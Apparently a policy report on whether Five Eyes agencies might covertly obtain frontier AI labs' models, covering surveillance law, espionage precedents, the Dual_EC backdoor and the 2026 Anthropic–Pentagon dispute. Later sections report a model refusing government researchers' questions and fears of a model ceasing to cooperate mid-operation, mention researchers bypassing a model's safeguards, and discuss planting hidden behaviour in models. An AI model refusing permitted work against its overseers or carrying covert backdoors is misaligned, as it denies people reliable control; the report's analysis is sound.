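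| June 2026 memorandum | Defence and intelligence agencies | Labs that cooperate | Wider use, and knowledge of a lab's defences |
| FISA section 702 | Mainly the NSA, with the FBI and CIA | Non-Americans abroad, through American providers | Users' data |
| Individual FISA orders | Mainly the FBI and NSA | Foreign powers and their agents | Users' data and a suspect's communications |
| Defense Production Act | The president and departments acting for him | American companies | Priority use, while a claim to weights is untested |
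| Export controls | The Commerce Department | Companies with controlled products | Nothing directly, but strong leverage |

### What American agencies may not do in secret

An American agency would need legal authority to take a lab's model weights without its consent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against hacking, exempts lawfully authorised intelligence activity by American agencies. The limits come instead from FISA, the Constitution and presidential orders.

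Inside the United States, FISA generally requires a court order for secret searches and electronic surveillance. The court must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. FISA counts companies incorporated in the United States as US persons, along with citizens and permanent residents. OpenAI and Anthropic are not plausibly agents of a foreign power, so a truthful application to break into either company should fail. An application against one employee suspected of spying for China could succeed, and investigators would then see whatever that employee worked on.

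The rules are weaker for Americans abroad. Since 2008 FISA has also required a court order to target them, but that requirement is in the same part of the Act as section 702 and had the same expiry date, so it may have lapsed in June too. Executive Order 12333 would still require probable cause that the American was a foreign power or its agent. This is the same test, but the Attorney General, a member of the president's cabinet, would apply it instead of a court.

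Order 12333 requires neither court approval nor individual probable cause for surveillance of foreigners abroad. Whether a company counts as a US person depends on where it is incorporated, so a British subsidiary of an American company probably would not. Google DeepMind, whose main British company is based in London, may therefore have less protection from the NSA than its parent in California.

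Lawful access also depends heavily on what counts as "targeting". When the NSA tapped Google's private links in MUSCULAR, it was looking for foreigners among Google's users and did not regard Google itself as the target. An agency could use the same reasoning to collect a lab's customer traffic abroad. That reasoning would be much harder to apply to model weights, because an agency wouldn't copy them to read a third person's messages.

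Two other rules in Order 12333 matter for labs. People working for an intelligence agency can't join an organisation in the United States without telling an appropriate official of that organisation about the link, except under procedures approved by the Attorney General. This restricts, but doesn't forbid, the undercover placements that the leaked 2004 briefing hinted at. The order also forbids agencies to ask anyone else to do what they may not do themselves, so the NSA can't lawfully ask GCHQ to break into an American lab. The rule is less clear about information that GCHQ offers without being asked.

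Executive Order 14086, which President Biden issued in 2022, bars agencies from collecting foreign companies' private commercial information or trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage. Agencies may still collect this information to protect the national security of the United States, its allies or its partners. An earlier version from 2014 specified that looking for sanctions violations, or for foreign governments' influence over companies, didn't count as seeking a competitive advantage.

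The exception covers a lot in AI. If a French lab's model were very good at hacking, the NSA could argue that it needed to know what the model could do and who might steal it. Under the order, the agency could study the weights for that purpose but not pass them to an American competitor. The president can also add new objectives for intelligence collection, and keep them secret if publishing them would endanger national security.

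A president can rewrite or revoke these orders without Congress, while only Congress can change FISA. But a statute doesn't guarantee compliance. After the September 2001 attacks, the NSA monitored some Americans' international communications on the president's authority, without the court orders that FISA required, and the public learned of it only in 2005. A lab can reasonably assume that these limits make a covert operation against it less likely, but they aren't a substitute for defending its weights.

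### Britain

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gives British agencies a hacking power with no close equivalent in American law. A "targeted equipment interference" warrant allows GCHQ to break into devices to obtain communications or "any other information", and it can name an organisation. A minister issues the warrant, and a senior judge, called a Judicial Commissioner, has to approve it. The permitted grounds are national security, serious crime, and the country's economic well-being where that also bears on national security.

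As worded, the Act could allow such a warrant to cover a London lab's model weights, because they are information on a device. The minister would have to believe that breaking in was necessary and proportionate, and would have to consider whether a less intrusive method, such as asking the lab, would work. So the warrant is legally available but would be hard to justify while the company is cooperating.

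GCHQ can also seek "bulk" warrants, which don't name individual targets and are aimed mainly at information about people outside Britain. For acts abroad, ministers can also use the Intelligence Services Act 1994 to protect officers from liability in Britain for what would otherwise be crimes. Neither power makes an act abroad legal in the country where it takes place.

The government can use a technical capability notice to order a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to help with warrants, which may include removing encryption that the operator itself applied. "Telecommunications operator" is a broad term in the Act and probably includes a chatbot service with British users. The company knows about the notice but needs permission to reveal that it has received one.

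The best-known notice went to Apple. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Britain had ordered Apple to give it a way into backups protected by the company's strongest encryption, for users anywhere in the world. Apple couldn't read those backups itself. Apple withdrew the encryption feature from Britain instead of building a way in, and challenged the order before a tribunal. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the American intelligence director, said Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Two months later the Financial Times reported a new notice covering only British users.

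The case suggests that an American company with enough money and political support can resist such a notice, although British users lost protection as a result. A similar notice to a lab would concern its users' conversations, which most chatbot companies can already read, so there would be less encryption to remove. It would not give Britain the model weights, because a notice only requires a company to maintain its ability to help with warrants and other requests for data.

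### Australia, Canada and New Zealand

Under Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018, an agency can ask a company for voluntary help, order it to help in ways it already can, or, with the approval of two ministers, order it to build a new capability. The Act can cover any company with an online service that has users in Australia. The Australian Signals Directorate can only request voluntary help, while the domestic security service and police can also issue compulsory orders.

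The Act forbids orders that would create a systemic weakness or stop a company from fixing one. An agency still needs a warrant for anything that required one before the Act. So these orders could help Australian police read a suspect's chats, but they were not designed to extract a company's own trade secrets. Like Britain's notices, they come with secrecy rules, so outsiders don't know whether a lab has received one.

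Canada's Communications Security Establishment can collect foreign intelligence, including by hacking, if a minister authorises it and an independent Intelligence Commissioner approves. It may not direct those activities at anyone in Canada or at Canadians, including companies incorporated in Canada, such as the AI developer Cohere. It can, however, assist the police or the domestic security service under their own warrants. A bill the government introduced in June 2025 proposed making electronic service providers build in capabilities for lawful access, much as Britain does.

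New Zealand's Intelligence and Security Act 2017 allows surveillance and hacking under warrants. Operations aimed at New Zealanders need approval from both a minister and a Commissioner of Intelligence Warrants, while a minister alone can approve other operations. A separate 2013 law requires phone and internet companies to be able to intercept traffic, and services that operate from abroad must also assist with interception. New Zealand has no frontier lab, so its most relevant power is spying on foreigners.

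### How far these powers reach a lab in the United States

The allies can either order companies to act or act in secret themselves, but neither works well against a lab whose people, servers and bank accounts are mostly in the United States.

| Power | What it could yield | Effect on a lab based in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| British or New Zealand hacking warrant, Canadian authorisation | Anything on the target's systems, including weights | The lab has no duty to help, and the hacking remains a crime in American law |
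| British technical capability notice | Easier access to users' data | Ministers can serve it abroad, but can't enforce the parts that concern hacking there |
| Australian assistance orders | Help with reaching users' data | They apply if the service has Australian users, but are hard to enforce without staff or assets in Australia |
| Data agreements with Washington | Users' data in serious criminal cases | They work well, but not against Americans or people in the United States |

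The data agreements in the last row are probably the most useful to Britain and Australia. Under a 2018 American law, the CLOUD Act, both countries can send American companies orders for users' data without going through the US government. The agreements cover serious crime, including terrorism, but not general intelligence gathering. British police could use one to get a suspect's conversations from OpenAI, but GCHQ could not use one to learn about a diplomat or an AI model.

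The American exemption for lawful intelligence work covers only American agencies. A GCHQ officer with a valid British warrant who hacked a lab in San Francisco would be breaking American law. The United States would be very unlikely to prosecute an ally's officer, but Britain could lose the lab's cooperation and perhaps some of Washington's.

A lab's offices abroad give the allies more leverage. Britain can serve orders on staff in London, who may have access to code and research documents held in the United States. It can also search a London building with a warrant, or make it difficult for the company to do business. A lab that doesn't want its weights within reach of British law can keep them off British servers and limit what British accounts can open.

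### Britain's testers lose their place in the queue

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as part of the government's science and technology department, tests new American models before release under voluntary arrangements with the labs. This is the most developed lawful way for any government outside the United States to see frontier models early, though AISI is not an intelligence agency.

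On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* lists Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The evidence for the request is therefore fairly good, although the White House didn't comment.

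The senior official explained the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. This is plausible, because a model that finds software flaws can find them in American systems too.

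Anthropic appears to have complied. It didn't give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model. It made the model available only to a set of American organisations and said it was working with the US government to include international partners as soon as possible. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged the gap in access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, and said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

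The two cases are consistent if the American government had finished with Astra before AISI saw it, but no public account gives the order of events. The cases show that the request is for a delay, not a permanent ban. A delay could still matter, because testing bodies and intelligence services are most interested in a model before its release.

The request was part of a wider policy. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the administration was keeping the most powerful models from allies, including countries that share intelligence with it. In October, Conner was still asking whether the unpublished framework prevents American labs from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's access will depend on Washington as well as on the labs' consent.

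## Have these agencies targeted friendly companies before?

Five Eyes agencies have secretly targeted companies in allied countries several times, and the NSA has very probably weakened encryption that American companies sold. In most known cases, the agencies wanted the communications that passed through a company or its products, and the company's own technology was only a means of getting them. No published case shows an agency stealing a friendly company's product for its own use, as it would by copying a lab's model weights.

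### Companies that carry other people's messages

The best-documented break-in is GCHQ's hack of Belgacom (now Proximus), Belgium's largest telecommunications company. Belgium is Britain's NATO ally, and the Belgian government owned most of the company. The Intercept's *How U.K. Spies Hacked a European Ally and Got Away With It* (2018) describes how GCHQ lured three engineers to a fake LinkedIn page that infected their computers. GCHQ stole their keys to the secure parts of the network and got in during 2011. It could then watch the data flowing through, including mobile phones' internet sessions.

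GCHQ was interested in Belgacom's customers. VRT NWS's *Britain’s GCHQ hacked Belgacom’s computers* reports that the intended target was BICS, a subsidiary that arranges international telephone and computer traffic, and that GCHQ intercepted NATO and EU communications. The Intercept describes spying on those bodies only as a possible motive. Belgian investigators couldn't work out exactly what GCHQ had taken, because they never fully decrypted the files where the malware stored it.

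GCHQ almost certainly hacked Belgacom. Leaked GCHQ slides describe the operation, and the malware contained the names of a hacking tool that appears in the Snowden files. Ronald Prins, whose company Fox-IT examined the malware, told The Intercept (2014) that he was convinced British and American intelligence used it. The Belgian newspaper De Standaard reported that prosecutors also had evidence independent of the leaks. The malware communicated with three internet addresses owned by a British company, according to Security Affairs' *The Belgacom hack was the work of the UK GCHQ intelligence agency*. The Brussels Times' *British intelligence hacked Belgacom then sabotaged investigation* adds that the addresses were thought to belong to front companies.

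When prosecutors asked Britain for help, the Home Office reportedly refused because helping "could jeopardise our sovereignty, security and public order" (South China Morning Post's *Belgium condemns UK over refusal to cooperate with inquiry*). The prosecutors reportedly concluded that they didn't have enough evidence to charge anyone.

Belgacom's email began to malfunction in the summer of 2012, but staff thought it was a routine fault and didn't find the intrusion until June 2013. GCHQ kept its access for at least a year and a half. Belgacom had to replace thousands of computers and committed more than $55 million to better security, while Britain faced no sanctions. An agency considering a similar operation against an allied lab would probably find this encouraging.

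SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose network carries payment instructions between banks, is a similar case with weaker evidence. In September 2013 the Brazilian broadcaster TV Globo showed NSA training slides that named SWIFT, and Der Spiegel reported that the NSA was collecting SWIFT messages in several ways, including from banks' printers. The Shadow Brokers' files from 2017 listed apparently compromised machines at EastNets, a Dubai company that connects banks to SWIFT. EastNets denied a breach, and SWIFT said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to its own network. The NSA very probably read some banks' messages, but it may have done so without breaking into SWIFT itself.

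The US Treasury was already lawfully obtaining SWIFT payment records, which it had subpoenaed since soon after the September 2001 attacks. An agreement with the EU has covered the arrangement since 2010. But the Treasury could search the records only to investigate terrorism and its financing. If the reports are right, the NSA wanted more than these terms allowed, so a lawful arrangement with a lab would not rule out covert collection for other purposes.

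### Companies that sold weakened encryption

An agency can also reach its targets through the company that makes their equipment. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to governments. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, reached a "handshake deal" with the American codebreaker William Friedman, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly became joint owners of Crypto AG.

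The CIA and the BND rigged Crypto AG's machines so that they could read what customers sent. More than 120 countries bought the equipment, and the two agencies shared the profits (Nehring, *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?*, 2020). The customers they spied on included NATO allies such as Italy and Spain. The Americans and Germans eventually fell out over how much the United States was eavesdropping on allies (The Diplomat, *What the Tale of Crypto AG Reveals*, 2020). The BND sold its half to the CIA in 1993, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. Most employees knew nothing about the operation, including Hans Bühler, a salesman whom Iran arrested in 1992 and held for almost a year on suspicion of spying.

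The evidence on Crypto AG is even better than on Belgacom. Journalists obtained a 96-page CIA history of the operation, and the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services (GPDel) investigated the case. The committee had no doubt that the history was authentic, though it found mistakes in the details about Switzerland (*Fall Crypto AG*, 2020).

The committee also found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known about the ownership since 1993. The service later used the weaknesses itself, with American consent, and kept this from successive defence ministers. A company's home government may therefore offer little help if its spies benefit from the operation. Alexander De Croo, then the Belgian minister responsible for telecoms, wondered aloud whether Belgian intelligence had agreed to the Belgacom hack, though he admitted he didn't have access to everything.

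Crypto AG was probably not unique. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates parts of the committee's findings, mentions a 2007 fact sheet on encryption devices. The fact sheet showed that many manufacturers built weaknesses into the devices they sold to some customers, and that the United States and some of its allies were behind the practice.

In American products, the best-known weakness is in the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Encryption needs random numbers to make its keys, so anyone who can predict them can decrypt the traffic. The generator keeps a secret number *s* and uses two fixed, public points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. In each round it does two things:

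- It outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of the point *sQ*.
- It replaces *s* with the horizontal coordinate of the point *sP*.

Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that *P* = *dQ*. The output leaves out only 16 bits of the coordinate, so this person can try all 65,536 possibilities and reconstruct *sQ*. Multiplying that point by *d* gives *dsQ*, which equals *sP*. This reveals the next value of *s* and makes every later output predictable. Nobody else could feasibly calculate *d* from *P* and *Q*.

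The NSA supplied the points in the standard. No outsider has shown that the agency kept *d*, but Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, considers it "fairly certain" that the backdoor exists.

RSA, a leading American security company, made the generator the default in BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies built into their products. Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a secret contract. That was more than a third of the relevant division's previous-year revenue, and RSA's adoption helped the NSA get the generator approved as a government standard, according to Computerworld New Zealand. RSA "categorically" denied the allegation and said it had decided on its own to use the technology (Silicon UK). Both accounts may be partly right, because RSA's denial concerned its knowledge and intentions more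 than the money, and the NSA could have paid for the default without explaining why it wanted it.

Juniper, another American company, used the same generator in its NetScreen firewalls, but with its own value of *Q*. In December 2015 it announced that it had found unauthorised code in the firewalls' software. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, showed that someone had changed *Q*, which let an eavesdropper decrypt VPN connections just by recording them. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2015) explained that versions from before and after the change also had a separate bug that exposed the generator's raw output. Even before the change, Juniper's customers may therefore have been vulnerable to whoever knew *d* for the original *Q*, if anyone did.

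The evidence of an American role at Juniper is weaker than at RSA. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the Pentagon had made some contracts conditional on using the generator, and that hackers linked to China had changed the parameter. Juniper told members of Congress in 2020 that an unnamed national government had converted a mechanism first created by the NSA, according to Reuters. If these reports are right, a weakness the NSA designed for its own use exposed an American company's customers to a foreign state.

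### When the company itself is the target

In all these cases the agencies used the company to reach someone else. They did the same in MUSCULAR, when they copied Google users' data, and the NSA did so when it altered Cisco equipment on its way to foreign buyers. Gemalto is slightly different because the SIM card keys were the company's own secrets, but the agencies wanted them so they could listen to phones.

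The clearest case of taking a company's technology involved Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer and not a friendly company. In March 2014 Der Spiegel and The New York Times reported that the NSA had broken into Huawei's network and copied the source code of some products. The NSA was looking for links between Huawei and the Chinese military, and it also wanted to exploit Huawei equipment to intercept the communications of targets who used it.

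The case of EADS, the European aerospace and defence group that is now Airbus, is harder to explain in this way. At its listening station in Bad Aibling, Bavaria, the BND searched traffic for terms that the NSA supplied. In April 2015 Der Spiegel reported that BND staff had noticed by 2008 that some of these terms concerned EADS, its helicopter subsidiary Eurocopter and French officials. Airbus filed a criminal complaint against persons unknown over suspected industrial espionage.

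The German government let a former federal judge, Kurt Graulich, examine the list of roughly 40,000 selectors that the BND had rejected, but never let parliament's own inquiry see it. Graulich concluded in October 2015 that the NSA had clearly broken its agreement with Germany, and that most of these selectors concerned European governments. The NSA's requests about EADS are well established, but the public doesn't know what the agency received or why it asked. A selector shows whose messages an agency wants, but not whether it is looking for a wing design, a bribe or a forbidden arms sale.

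An older case makes the last two more plausible. In 1995 The Baltimore Sun reported that the NSA had intercepted faxes and phone calls between Airbus, the Saudi national airline and the Saudi government, found that Airbus agents were offering bribes, and told American officials backing a rival bid from Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. The American companies won the $6 billion contract. James Woolsey, who ran the CIA at the time, wrote in 2000 that the United States spied on European companies because they paid bribes. He added that most European technology wasn't worth stealing.

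Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, appeared with SWIFT in the NSA slides that taught new staff how to target private computer networks. TV Globo had no evidence of what the agency had obtained, or whether it had got into Petrobras's computers at all, so the evidence is weaker than for EADS. President Dilma Rousseff said that if the report was true, the motive was economic and strategic, since Petrobras was no threat to any country's security.

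The timing seemed to support her, because Brazil was about to auction the rights to Libra, a huge offshore oil field. But no American company joined the only consortium that bid in October 2013. That's evidence against the theory that the NSA was helping American bidders, though it doesn't rule out an interest in Brazil's oil policy.

### What Washington denies

The US government doesn't deny spying on foreign companies. On the day TV Globo reported on Petrobras, James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, said it was no secret that American agencies collected economic and financial information. He said they did not steal foreign companies' trade secrets "on behalf of" American companies, or give those companies intelligence to make them more competitive. Later presidential orders, including President Biden's in 2022, made most of that position a rule.

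Critics argue that this distinction allows a lot of economic spying. A trade negotiator who has read Airbus's emails can help Boeing without sending Boeing anything, which is close to what reportedly happened in Saudi Arabia. In June 2015 WikiLeaks published a 2012 American intelligence order for reports on French companies' negotiations over any foreign contract worth $200 million or more. The order is much better evidence for the critics than the Petrobras slides, which only name one company, because it describes routine collection on an ally's commercial deals.

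The documents show that American agencies collected commercial information about companies in friendly countries, and that some of it went to trade officials. They don't show an agency giving a foreign company's designs to an American competitor. Journalists had years to look for such a handover, so its absence is some evidence that none happened. But newspapers published only part of Snowden's archive, and training slides are unlikely to mention illegal favours to companies. The official position is probably true as worded, and it doesn't forbid agencies from taking a company's secrets for the government's own use.

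### The custom among the five

By custom, the five countries don't spy on each other's people. The custom developed around the 1946 agreement and was never as firm as an enforceable treaty. President Obama said in February 2014 that the United States did not have a no-spy agreement with any country.

In November 2013 the Guardian published a draft NSA directive from 2005 that described this understanding and listed exceptions. The draft allowed the NSA to target people and communications systems in the other four countries without those countries' consent if doing so was in America's best interests and necessary for its national security. The NSA could go ahead even after a partner had refused to cooperate. The head of its signals intelligence directorate would have to approve the operation, and staff would have to keep it from the partner. The Guardian could not establish whether the NSA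 ever adopted the draft. It also reported that in 2007 Britain had agreed to let the NSA keep and analyse Britons' phone numbers and email addresses that it had collected incidentally.

The draft shows that NSA officials considered breaking the custom and wanted senior approval before doing so. No published case shows a Five Eyes agency hacking a company based in one of the other four countries. The Intercept's account of GCHQ's hacking targets names Ireland, India and South Africa, among other countries, but none of the other four members, although its list isn't complete. Still, GCHQ helped the NSA tap an American company's private links in MUSCULAR, so the custom doesn't protect a company's customers when the agencies work together.

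Google DeepMind in London should therefore be safer from the NSA than Mistral in Paris. France is an American ally, but being one did not protect companies in Belgium or Germany.

### Which precedents apply to AI developers

An AI lab resembles a telecommunications company because it holds many people's conversations, and a weapons maker because its product is a capability governments care about. The matches in the table are inferences, since none of the cases involved an AI developer.

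| What an agency might want | Nearest precedents | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Users' conversations | Belgacom, SWIFT, MUSCULAR | American agencies can often compel an American lab to hand over foreigners' data |
| A hidden weakness in a model that others use | Crypto AG, RSA, Juniper | Labs replace their models often, so a weakness may not last |
| Plans, test results and customer lists | EADS, Petrobras | Nobody outside knows what the agencies obtained |
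| The weights or the training methods | Huawei | Huawei was a Chinese company, and its code was useful for breaking into its customers' equipment |

The evidence is strongest for the top row and applies best to labs outside the Five Eyes. A European lab whose chatbot serves ministries and armed forces would be in much the same position as Belgacom. An agency would probably start with the engineers who run the service, as GCHQ did at Belgacom.

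A government that buys a foreign AI model can't easily check whether the maker has given it a hidden behaviour, just as Crypto AG's customers couldn't easily check their encryption machines. The RSA case suggests that an agency wouldn't need to break in or recruit anyone who understood the plan. It might only need to recommend a technical standard or a training dataset and pay the company to adopt it. No one has produced evidence that this has happened to an AI model, and Juniper's experience is a good reason not to try it, since other states can find the same weakness.

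The comparison with weapons makers suggests only that an agency which asked about EADS would plausibly want to know what a lab's next model can do, who is buying it and whether any buyer is under sanctions. It could learn all this from emails and test reports.

None of these cases is a close precedent for stealing a friendly lab's model weights. That isn't very reassuring, because agencies had little reason to steal friendly companies' products they could buy, and a leading lab's weights are not normally for sale. Woolsey's remark about European technology doesn't apply in reverse, since the most capable models are American and the allies have good reason to think them worth stealing.

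## When would an agency have a motive to use covert means against a domestic or allied lab?

An American agency has little reason to break into an American lab while it can buy, request or demand most of what it would steal. An allied agency that Washington has cut off from American models has a stronger motive, but it would lose a great deal if the Americans found out. The best public test so far is the US government's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, when parts of the government lost access to Anthropic's models and every response that became public was legal or commercial.

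### What an agency might want

The table lists five possible aims. Its entries are inferences from what labs do and what governments can already ask of them.

| Aim | What could make spying unnecessary | When that might not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Using a model | Buying it, or buying a rival's | The lab forbids some uses, and no rival's model is as good |
| Checking what a lab has built | Testing before release | The lab holds a model back, or the agency doubts its account |
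| Reading users' conversations | A legal order to the lab | The lab or the user is beyond the law's reach |
| Finding foreign spies in the lab | Working with the lab's security team | The agency suspects somebody senior |
| Delaying or altering a model | An open order to stop a release | The lab is abroad, or the change has to stay secret |

For an agency that wants to use a model, a stolen copy is only as useful as its lead over the models on sale. That lead can disappear quickly. Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April 2026, and by August Defense One was describing a growing family of models from several developers with similar hacking abilities. A stolen copy is also awkward to use. It needs a lot of AI chips and engineers who understand it, and although a small hacking unit could hide where it came from, a military that gave it to thousands of staff and contractors could hardly do so.

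An agency that wants to check on a lab has a better reason for secrecy, because a voluntary test covers only the models that the lab submits. If officials feared that a lab was hiding something dangerous, they couldn't rely on the lab's answer.

An agency could still ask the lab's business partners. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing power, found a way round the safeguards on one of Anthropic's new models. People who spoke to Bloomberg said Amazon and the government were in contact about it before Washington acted (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*, 2026).

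### A simple model

Suppose a covert operation has a chance *p* of obtaining something worth *V* to the agency, and a chance *d* of exposure, which would cost the agency *L*. On average the operation is worth:

*pV* − *dL*

A covert operation is worthwhile for an agency only if its expected value exceeds that of lawful access. That expected value is *pV* − *dL*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of what the agency obtains, *d* is the chance of detection and *L* is the loss if detected. With invented numbers of *p* = 0.5, *V* = 100, *d* = 0.2 and *L* = 200, the operation is worth 50 − 40 = 10.

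| Lawful access is worth | Loss if exposed (*L*) | Covert action is worth | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 200 | 10 | Lawful access |
| 0 | 200 | 10 | Covert action |
| 0 | 300 | −10 | Neither |

With no lawful route, the break-even loss is 250. Nobody can estimate the loss from a future scandal that precisely, so two sensible officials could disagree about whether to approve the same operation.

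An agency can also spy on a lab that already supplies it, but the operation then gains only what lawful access leaves out. If lawful access provides 90 of the 100, the operation adds at most 10. With a one-in-two chance of success, the expected gain is at most 5, against an expected loss of 40. Exposure would probably also end the lawful access, which would increase the expected loss.

The chance of exposure also rises the longer the operation lasts. If the lab had a 2 percent chance of noticing an intruder each month, it would have about a 22 percent chance over a year and 38 percent over two. With the other numbers unchanged, a two-year operation would be worth about −27. An agency might therefore find it worthwhile to copy the weights once but not to read the lab's research for two years, unless the research was worth much more to it.

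The formula treats illegality as one more drawback to weigh, but an agency that obeys the law would rule out some operations whatever the result of the calculation. It also assumes that the official who approves the operation bears the loss. Britain faced few consequences for hacking Belgacom, and someone who reasons from that case may set *L* too low for a company with better lawyers and more influence in Washington.

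### An American agency and an American lab

Lawful access is most valuable when both the agency and the lab are American, and exposure of a covert operation would probably do the most damage there too. Anthropic reportedly has engineers working inside the NSA, and several labs let the government test models before release. If the NSA secretly copied one lab's weights and the public found out, all the labs would have reason to withdraw that help. The agency would also have to answer to Congress and the courts.

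The government has little need to sabotage a domestic lab either. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department was enough to take two of Anthropic's models off the market the same evening.

An agency might still have a motive to use covert means if it planned a use that the lab had refused, or if it suspected the executives it would have to ask. Officials might also want to hide a project from Congress or other parts of the government. These situations are unusual, but the first nearly happened in 2026.

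### The dispute over the Pentagon's terms

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described Claude as the only frontier AI tool then available in classified settings, so the Pentagon had no quick replacement.

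On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and officials gave the company until that Friday to accept their terms. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that they threatened otherwise to declare it a supply-chain risk and invoke the Defense Production Act to use its software anyway. Amodei said in a statement that officials would invoke the Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. The threat was therefore about changing the terms on a model the Pentagon already had, and no public account describes a demand for the weights.

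Anthropic refused. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on 27 February and made it formal on 3 March. The threat to use the Defense Production Act was not carried out. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said the designation covered only the use of Claude in work done directly under the department's contracts, and promised to challenge it in court.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal court in California rejected the designation under one of them. The court called it unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

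The appeals court held that the second law doesn't require bad intent by the company. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) sets out the evidence the court accepted. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department worried that people could die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation.

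Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government urged the court to deny the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Other officials were trying to work with the company throughout. By mid-April the White House was discussing how to deploy Mythos Preview across the federal government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Three days later, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the military was using Anthropic's tools more widely while arguing in court that they were a threat. The NSA had the best means of stealing the model, but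 it already had access by agreement, even though it belongs to the department that had blacklisted Anthropic.

### The June shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and went to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive work. Three days later the US government barred all foreign nationals from both, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence that someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic did not think this justified recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, but it complied at once. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it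 switched off both versions for everyone.

The order may have had another reason. One person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos (*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Semafor also reported that, according to White House adviser David Sacks, Amodei had refused to fix the flaw. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

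The shutdown also affected the NSA. In Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, one person familiar with the matter said that some analysts had learned on a Friday that they would lose the model, and another said that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that the NSA's red teams, who test the government's own networks by attacking them, had lost access because their permission came through Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

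| Date | What happened | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The order arrives at 5:21 pm, and Anthropic switches off both models | 0 |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some American organisations | 14 |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | 18 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to users worldwide | 19 |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates, which explain why accounts differ. The export controls lasted 18 days, but the public went without the model for 19, the figure De Mooy uses. The NSA could have been without it for a shorter or longer time. Defense One later called the NSA's loss temporary but gave no date for its end.

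The dispute left the government with better lawful access than before. Anthropic promised to give designated officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, to assign staff to work beside the government's testers, and to provide computing power for government research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on releasing future models and to report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic had already been cooperating for nearly two years, so not all of this resulted from the order. But the pressure evidently didn't make the company less willing to cooperate, and it's hard to see what a break-in could have added that was worth the risk.

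### Why this is a weak test

The dispute fits the view that American agencies prefer open pressure to spying, but it would probably have looked the same if they also spied. The government itself closed the access both times, when the Pentagon chose to drop Claude and when the Commerce Department's order caused the June shutdown. An NSA officer who stole Mythos 5 that month would have been working around their own government, which is much stranger than working around a company.

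The 18-day June shutdown was also too short for a new operation. The altered equipment that the NSA sent to Syria took several months to make contact. An agency that wanted to keep access during the shutdown would have needed a way in already, so an agency that expects to lose access has a reason to prepare while relations are still good. Signs of that preparation would date from before access closed.

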